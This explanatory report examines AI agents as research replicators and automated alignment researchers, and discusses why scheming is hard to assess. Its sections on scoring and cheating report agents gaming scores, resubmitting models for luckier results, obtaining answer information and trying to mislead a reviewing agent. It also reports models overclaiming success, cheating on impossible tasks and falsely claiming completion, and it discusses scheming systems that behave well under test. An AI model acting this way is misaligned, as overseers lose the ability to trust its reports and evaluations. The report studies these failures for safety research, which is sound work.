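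Mismatches between papers and code are common in conference papers too. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 100 papers from a leading machine learning conference. Only 8 papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of the agent's findings and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial. This audit measured different things from *Into the Unknown*, so the two failure rates are not comparable. Without a human baseline, the 114 failures in *Into the Unknown* do not show how much worse agents are than people.

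### Repeating published results

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested whether agents could repeat the central result of 100 papers from the same conference. For each paper, they chose one number in advance, usually from the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim, and set a tolerance and a computing budget. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying satellite images. The difficulty depended on what the original authors had released:

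| Released by the authors | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the test | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

The first row is reproduction, and the last is closer to replication, although the agent uses the same data. Four agents (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2) each tried every paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Claude, GPT and Gemini models were not tested because of cost, and they might well have done better.

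Claude Sonnet 5 graded each attempt from 0 to 10 using the logs and saved outputs, and a score of 8 or more counted as success. It treated the agent's own report as unverified and gave zero to any number copied from the paper. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders' (F1 of 0.82). The agents' own verdicts were unreliable, with some overcounting their successes and others undercounting them. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes when the grader confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the grader counted 27.

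In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the agent, the hardware, the seed or the paper, because nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines. Another 63 attempts failed because the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A person can do much better than 15% without the original code. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes how one researcher tried to reimplement 255 papers and succeeded with 162 (64%). Those papers were older, so the comparison is rough.

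Because these rates are low, a failed replication by an AI agent can be much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an agent can replicate 15% of true claims and wrongly appears to replicate 1% of false ones. A success then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.15 / 0.01 = 15, while a failure multiplies them by 0.85 / 0.99 = 0.86. A reader who began 80% confident in the claim would be 98% confident after a success and still 77% confident after a failure.

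### Training an agent to replicate

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tried to train an agent that is better at repeating experiments. They made 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour on a seventh of a GPU to repeat the experiment behind that figure, on a smaller scale if necessary. The trained agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5.

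A judge, also Codex with GPT-5.5, scored each attempt on its resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the experiment, use of computing and integrity. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 machine learning tasks it had trained on and on 60% of 68 held-out tasks from other sciences. Before this training, the same model with the same coding tool was the weakest agent in the test.

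Faraday was trained to raise this judge's scores and its rivals were not, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the judge's preferences. However, rewriting the prompt for Codex over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, barely closed the gap. The judge is also questionable, because its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The experts also agreed little with one another, at 0.30. Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. In another comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen cases where the judge already strongly favoured it.

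Some of the attempts show why a matching figure is weak evidence of replication. One figure shows whether a game-playing agent can apply learned skills to new tasks. Claude's best attempt gave the agent ready-made skills, so it did not test whether learned skills transfer. Faraday had the agent learn the skills first.

### The case for and against AI replicators

The main argument for using agents is their low cost. Attempts in RECLAIM cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, and 23% of the papers examined had at least one claim that the agents contradicted or disputed. But large experiments are still expensive to repeat. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports a median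 cost of about $8,900 for fully repeating one of ICML's most prominent papers.

The main argument against having a second AI agent repeat an experiment is that it may share the first agent's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula given earlier for ensembles, averaging three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate, so the problem may grow as models improve. Shared errors also affect safety evidence gathered by similar models.

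Starting again with the same model may not help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found no significant difference between a model's reviews in a fresh session and its reviews in the session that produced the work. In an earlier test by Song, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. A model can also make the same mistake in independent runs, as happened in three runs of the light-detector experiment.

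A replicator has an advantage over a forecaster or reviewer because it runs an experiment. If a method does not work, the output can show this whatever the model expected. Shared errors are more likely to affect the choices around the experiment, such as which baseline to use or how to interpret the result. Replicators also disagree quite often. In the conference project, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so readers at least knew which papers to examine more closely.

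Nobody yet knows how often an AI replicator would confirm a false claim, and the 1% in the calculation above was a guess. RECLAIM and Replica both reward agreement with the published result, and in RECLAIM the agent knows the target number from the start. To measure how often this error occurs, researchers could mix in claims they know to be false and count how many the agent confirms. They could also use a model from another developer, give it the question and the data but not the original code or result, and let it choose and tune its own baseline.

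## Two experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published two experiments in which AI agents, which it calls *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), worked on alignment problems. In April, nine agents far outscored two human researchers at using a weak model to train a stronger one. In August, teams of agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models and outscored proposals from 28 safety researchers. In both experiments, the agents' methods had gone through far more trial and error than the methods they beat.

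### Weak-to-strong supervision

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with answers that are sometimes wrong. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers study a substitute called *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a small model stands in for people and a larger one for the more capable system. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2023. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated their work with open models, describes three models:

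- The *weak teacher* is a small model that learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
- The *strong student* is a larger model that learns only from the teacher's labels.
- The *ceiling* is a copy of the larger model that learns from correct answers.

The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

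Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat replies. The teacher is right 60% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 of the 20 percentage points between them, which is a PGR of 0.23. A student that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. A student that copied its teacher exactly, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

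Dividing by the gap also magnifies noise. A chance error of one point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.2 when it is 5 points.

### Nine agents against four tuned methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the open Qwen family. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data: training on all the teacher's labels, training only on its confident labels, drawing out the student's own knowledge without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best PGR was 0.23.

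Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They shared findings and code, and could use the researchers' implementations of the four baselines. Within five days they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

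If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the baselines, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents found methods that scored much better than the tuned baselines, but the experiment did not test how well the existing methods would have done with the same effort.

One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This is a small change to one of the four baselines, yet it scored 0.68, about three times the best baseline's score. The second stage may be that valuable, or the original baseline may have had poor settings. Giving both versions the same number of tuning runs would help show which explanation is right.

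A more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust, and averaged the predictions of 16 trained models. A fair baseline would be an ensemble of 16 models trained with an older method, but Wen and colleagues do not list one. Another useful check would be to replace contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, since the two had performed almost equally well in earlier work. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually ran extensive ablations and removed parts that did not help, but the agents judged those ablations by the same scores they were trying to raise.

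EleutherAI's earlier results are another reason for caution about methods developed on one dataset. It tested several additions to plain weak-to-strong training on 21 datasets, using a similar small teacher and a student of 8 billion parameters, and none helped consistently. Dropping examples where a simple probe of the student disagreed with the teacher's label generally did worse than plain training. An agent's method that scored 0.75 relies partly on the same idea. It may work because of its other parts, or because it suits the chat data.

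### Unlimited scoring and hidden shortcuts

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set. They allowed unlimited submissions because a limit prevented cheating only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

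Luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. If each score had a chance error of one point and the gap were 20 points, the best of 1,000 variants with no real benefit would appear to gain about 0.16 in PGR, while the agents gained 0.74. But agents that build on their earlier scores can inflate a result by more than 0.16, so the PGR of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

Cheating was a more serious problem. Some agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, some kept the luckiest of many training runs, and some obtained information about the answers that they were not supposed to have. The researchers had not predicted any of these tactics. They disqualified the entries in which they detected cheating, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

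The researchers had included *out-of-distribution* tests, which use examples of a different kind from the training data. The maths tests used problems from another source, and the coding tests used harder problems. Such tests should expose a method that has learned a quirk of its training examples, but some of the shortcuts in maths and coding still worked on them. This is probably because the candidate answers to the new questions were produced in the same way as before, so the new examples could share the old flaw.

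Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit, and used the maths and coding data only to test the finished methods.

### Transfer to new tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

The tests on new tasks are the best evidence that the agents found something real, because the agents had not developed their methods on maths or coding data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it scored about double the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. This method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

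The researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but could not change the methods themselves. They tried only two methods, and both tasks were known to contain shortcuts. A method developed on chat data would not have been designed to use those shortcuts, though it might still learn them during training. A new task on which nobody had found a shortcut would be a better test.

Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* described this as the main limitation and reported that the winning method's effect had disappeared in production.

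That account is probably wrong about which method Anthropic tried. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best. It estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects those labels before training. On Anthropic's data, the preferences were too weak for the method to correct much. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of measuring the preferences and suspect that a better one would help. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the 0.97 method, which may never have been tested in production. It shows, as Anthropic acknowledges, that a method can depend on a property of one model and dataset that is missing elsewhere.

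### The August experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) to behave better. Four other agents first surveyed the published methods. The search ran until progress stopped, for at most 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

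| Alignment failure | Behaviour to reduce | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguised wording | 67% |
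| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
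| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score after training − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

This has the same form as PGR, but with a perfect score as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 40%. If the method makes no progress on even one benchmark, the combined score is zero.

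Before training, an agent had to write a short paper giving its method, data, settings and reasons for expecting the method to work. The system then froze this text, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the result. One monitoring agent checked that the code used no benchmark data and no answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the paper matched the code.

These frozen papers record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, so readers know how many attempts the best method for each failure was chosen from. They also expose mismatches between paper and code before anyone sees a score. But freezing an explanation does not test it. An agent can state in advance that a method will work by making the model care about truth, but a high score will not show whether the method worked that way.

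### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The agents never received scores from it, and the operating system blocked them from reading its data. On all ten of these benchmarks, the method that scored highest in the agents' search beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark for each failure to choose one of the leading methods for further tests. Because this choice turned the benchmark into a validation set, they used other tests for the final evaluation.

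One was Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvements mostly held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the agents' methods could have benefited if Claude models share a mistaken idea of good behaviour. Still, nobody had selected the methods by their Petri scores, so these results are better evidence than the figures in the table.

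An appendix suggests that the last part of each search achieved little. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking (lower scores are safer):

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

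The middling method was about as safe as the winner in both cases. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that matters in an audit, the small models may have been close to the best behaviour they could learn, or the winners may have scored higher by luck. Chen and colleagues had too few methods to tell these explanations apart.

Another appendix shows why one held-out benchmark is not enough. When a team tried to raise its score on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. Of two other benchmarks from the usual set, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). But it closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark that the main experiment had held out. A researcher who looked only at that held-out result would have concluded that the method worked generally.

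### Losses that the capability check allowed

Training can make a model safer and less useful at the same time. An extreme null model for safety refuses every request, so it never helps with anything harmful. In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues audited ten dimensions of safety together and rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap but failed this check, so the reported result was the 22% closed by the best method that passed.

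The main experiment tested models on general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. A method was rejected only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay wholly below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by about 11 to 13 points before being rejected.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. If every score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand experiments. Ten drops by chance are more likely than that because some of the methods share an untrained model and all use the same questions, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. The paper's abstract says that the methods improve safety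 "while preserving general capability". Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says "largely preserving", which fits the data better.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline consisted of 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and had to follow the same rules as the agents. Chen and colleagues then implemented each proposal and trained it with three seeds. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

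The human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The 6.4 hours are for a team of five agents, or about 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of revision and the upward bias from choosing the best score, and say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's announcement gives more prominence to a less equal comparison. It reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 70% of the gap, even though its inventor never saw it run.

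A fairer test of ideas would compare the human proposals with the agents' first proposals, before any scores came back, while testing who does better research would require letting people revise their methods too. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to separating ideas from revision. They started 30 new searches from the human proposals and 30 from directions the agents chose, and both groups reached similar scores after the same amount of revision. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage in the original comparison probably came from revision. However, agents could abandon a human idea after trying it, and on jailbreaks the searches soon converged on the same kind of method wherever they had started.

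The agents' lower cost is a better argument for using them. They cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the GPUs, while the researchers received $150 an hour. A developer who wants a better-behaved model and does not care who had the idea may get more from 150 cheap attempts than from one good proposal.

### The missing baseline

The August experiment compared the agents' methods with untrained models and human proposals, but it omitted an obvious baseline, the leading published method for each failure, tuned as thoroughly as the agents' own. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents may have improved these techniques, or anyone who tuned the published versions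 may have been able to achieve most of the gain.

The nearest thing to this baseline is an ablation on sycophancy, in which Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could try. Each version had at least 150 attempts:

| What the agents could use | Best share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
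| Anything permitted | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself. For example, it might learn to give a user with a mistaken belief the same answer the copy gives to a neutral question. Adding this known technique alone achieved 71% of the unrestricted result. The winning method also used *activation steering* to push the frozen copy away from sycophancy, which made its outputs better to learn from.

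This suggests that the agents added something to the published technique, but the evidence is weak because each version ran only once. In another set of single runs, the researchers removed parts of the agents' working environment. The full version closed 23.3% of the gap over its first 150 scored methods, while a version without internet access closed 29.4%. Losing the internet is unlikely to have helped, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same version differed more than the versions differed from each other. The 7.7 points between self-distillation and the unrestricted search could therefore be chance, though the jump from ordinary fine-tuning to self-distillation is less likely to be.

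None of these restricted searches is quite the right baseline, because agents still designed every method. The searches were also not tested on the held-out benchmark or Petri. A direct test would tune only the ordinary settings of the published sycophancy technique over 150 runs, and repeat the whole search several times. To test the claim that agents are good at discovery, the baseline would be 150 independent proposals from Claude Opus 4.8 with no feedback between them. Removing the shared forum was a partial step towards this, and the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each agent could still learn from its own results.

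### Cheating in the August experiment

Claude Sonnet 5 read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged suspicious ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed those in full and confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4% of the total. In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, as Arcadia's agents had done in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The others tried to imitate a benchmark or to mislead the agent that reviewed proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

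The 2.4% counts only cheating that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed, and the agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it says this may not hold for future models. The rate is also low partly because of how cheating is defined. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores does not count as cheating, but it produces the same kind of false gain as submitting one model 150 times.

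### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

In April, agents developed a method on small models, and the researchers then tried to transfer it to a production model. In August, Chen and colleagues let an agent work directly on a production model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could choose the training data but not the training method.

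After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. It contained about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

The agent had been trying to raise this same Petri score and kept the best of more than 50 results, so the 65% is probably too high. The released model is also a difficult baseline to interpret, because Anthropic's full training covers many more situations than the ten failures in the audit, and the 72% does not measure how well the model handles those other situations. Anthropic says the agent's data were roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure, but that figure compares a narrow task with a much broader one.

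A more informative baseline would be 2,400 examples that a person picked from the same public datasets in an afternoon. If those closed 60% of the gap, the early model would have been easy to improve, whereas if they closed 20%, most of the agent's gain would be due to its search. A separate audit that the agent had not optimised against would show how much of the 65% was real. Further training on other tasks would show whether the improvement lasts, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

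### Anthropic's case for the results

Anthropic argues that agents can run so many cheap experiments that quantity may make up for poorer judgement about which ideas are promising, though it does not claim that its models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. People would then spend less time proposing methods and more time designing evaluations that agents cannot exploit. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

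The results support this better than they support the comparisons with human researchers. The agents produced, at low cost, methods that worked on unseen data. A developer could use those methods today after checking for lost abilities, even if a well-tuned older method would have done as well. But the argument depends on good evaluations, and the agents found shortcuts in the April tests that their designers had not expected.

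Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no clear measure of success. Neither experiment tested this, because Anthropic chose problems that a computer could score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research is more dangerous where people must judge the results, because they can miss an agent's errors.

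## Alignment questions that have no reliable score

A baseline is useful only when a score exists for comparing it with the new method, and some alignment questions, unlike those in Anthropic's experiments, have no such score. One is whether a new AI system is *scheming*, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming system would try to behave well whenever it recognised a test, so good test results do not rule out scheming.

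*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that handing such questions to research agents could lead to disaster even if the agents are not scheming.

### The argument

The plan they examine works in generations. Agents and human researchers study how to align the next generation of agents, then produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which join the work on the generation after that. The argument against relying on this plan has four steps:

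1. *A safety assessment rests on indirect evidence.* Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone must then judge how much each result reveals about the real system, and combine the results.
2. *These judgements are fuzzy and hard to supervise.* A task is *fuzzy* if it has no clear criterion of success. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy in this sense, but people do it reliably. A task is *hard to supervise* if people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether".
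3. *Training passes the errors on.* Agents learn from human approval. Where people consistently make a mistake, their approval rewards it, and reviewers with the same blind spot then miss it. This requires no intent to deceive.
4. *Trial and error cannot fix the result.* Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the aether. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

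*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, expands on the last step. A company could train an AI to make money in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, then by running a business. Each stage gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but the company can survive a failure and learn from it. The most direct test of alignment would be to release a possibly misaligned superintelligence.

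People make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of agents may be harder to find:

- Training pushes agents towards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
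- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to hurry.
- Agents may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. It is strongest for shared mistakes, since language models' forecasting errors are much more strongly correlated than people's usually are. As evidence of unreliable work, the paper cites Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught these cases, so they do not show how many others go undetected. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, and nobody has counted the undetected errors of either scientists or AI systems.

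### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Suppose ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if a system is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so together they favour safety by 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if the ten are in effect one study repeated, so that any error in the first also affects the rest, together they favour safety by only 3 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of scheming at one in four.

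Most real evidence will fall between these extremes. Suppose all the studies assume that the system cannot recognise a test. If that is false, a scheming system passes every study as easily as a safe one. If the probability that it is false is q, then n favourable studies support safety by a ratio of

1 / (q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ)

to 1.

| Chance of the shared flaw | 1 study | 3 studies | 10 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
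| 0% | 3 | 27 | 59,049 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 21 | 100 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, no number of studies can raise the ratio above 10 to 1. Three studies bring it to 7.5 to 1, and a thousand more would add only 2.5. The money would be better spent investigating the assumption the studies share. If that reduced the chance of a flaw to 1%, ten studies would bring the ratio to about 100 to 1.

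Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Even if each paper were correct given its assumptions, the combined assessment would still be far too confident. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when papers use the same interpretability technique, but others may be unknown. Letting an agent select the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's selection.

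Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when their failures are independent, and one time in ten when their failures are perfectly correlated. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. This conclusion came from reasoning rather than measurement, so it does not give a value for q.

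### Planted errors

Researchers who cannot score an agent's conclusion can still test its judgement on cases where they know the answer. For example, they can plant errors and count how many the agent finds.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict which patients would die or become dependent on others. They planted one flaw, such as a reversed effect for a known risk factor, in each of 24 copies and mixed these with 8 unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could see only the models' predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for.

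GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. A developer who knew only about the 69 successes would trust the agent's reports too much.

Omissions are harder to find than mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that all measures had been reported, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported ones. This matters for safety assessments, where the most serious flaw may be a test that nobody ran.

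*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) has the planted errors closest to alignment research. Its benchmark pairs 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers with flawed copies, typically made by changing about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the sounder design both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best models succeeded on 78% to 79% of the pairs.

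That score is better than it sounds. The researchers had removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models, and human reviewers judged only about 86% of a sample to be valid, so even a perfect judge might score only about 90%. The pattern in the mistakes is more worrying. Models often preferred a flawed design because it was more specific, followed common practice or disclosed the step that was wrong. These features probably reassure human reviewers too.

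All these tests use only errors that somebody thought of beforehand. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch the mistakes Bowkis and colleagues fear most, the ones reviewers do not know to look for.

### Null cases

An agent that finds fault with everything will catch every planted error. To identify such an agent, researchers also need a null case, in which the agent studies something known to lack the problem.

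In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims and criticised every valid one. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers caught planted flaws almost every time but also flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged fewer than one in ten of most systems' criticisms of clean copies of papers to be clearly false. This figure can't be compared directly with the others because it is a share of criticisms rather than of sound papers criticised, and real papers usually have some weakness to criticise. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

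Alignment researchers have built many test models with planted behaviours but have less consistently included models without them for comparison. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, and to deny it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits through ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

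That missing false-positive rate determines how strong the evidence from a positive report is. Suppose an agent reports secret flattery in 58% of audits of models trained to flatter. If it also reports it in 29% of audits of normal models, a report is only twice as likely when the model was trained to flatter as when it was not. If the rate for normal models is 1%, a report is 58 times as likely.

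False alarms can be common even among human experts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. They wrongly flagged all three that were not and classified only one of the five correctly, though a rival team had tried to make those three look suspicious. With further methods, they classified two correctly. False alarm rates can also vary between behaviours. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested its procedure on a model with no planted behaviour and found false confession rates of at most 1.5% for 12 of 14 behaviours but 16.5% for the other two.

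A perfect null case for scheming would be a model as capable as the new system and known not to scheme. Nobody can supply one, because establishing that such a model isn't scheming is the original problem. Researchers can use weaker models instead, but someone must then judge whether the false-alarm rate on those models also applies to the new system.

### Agents with opposite beliefs

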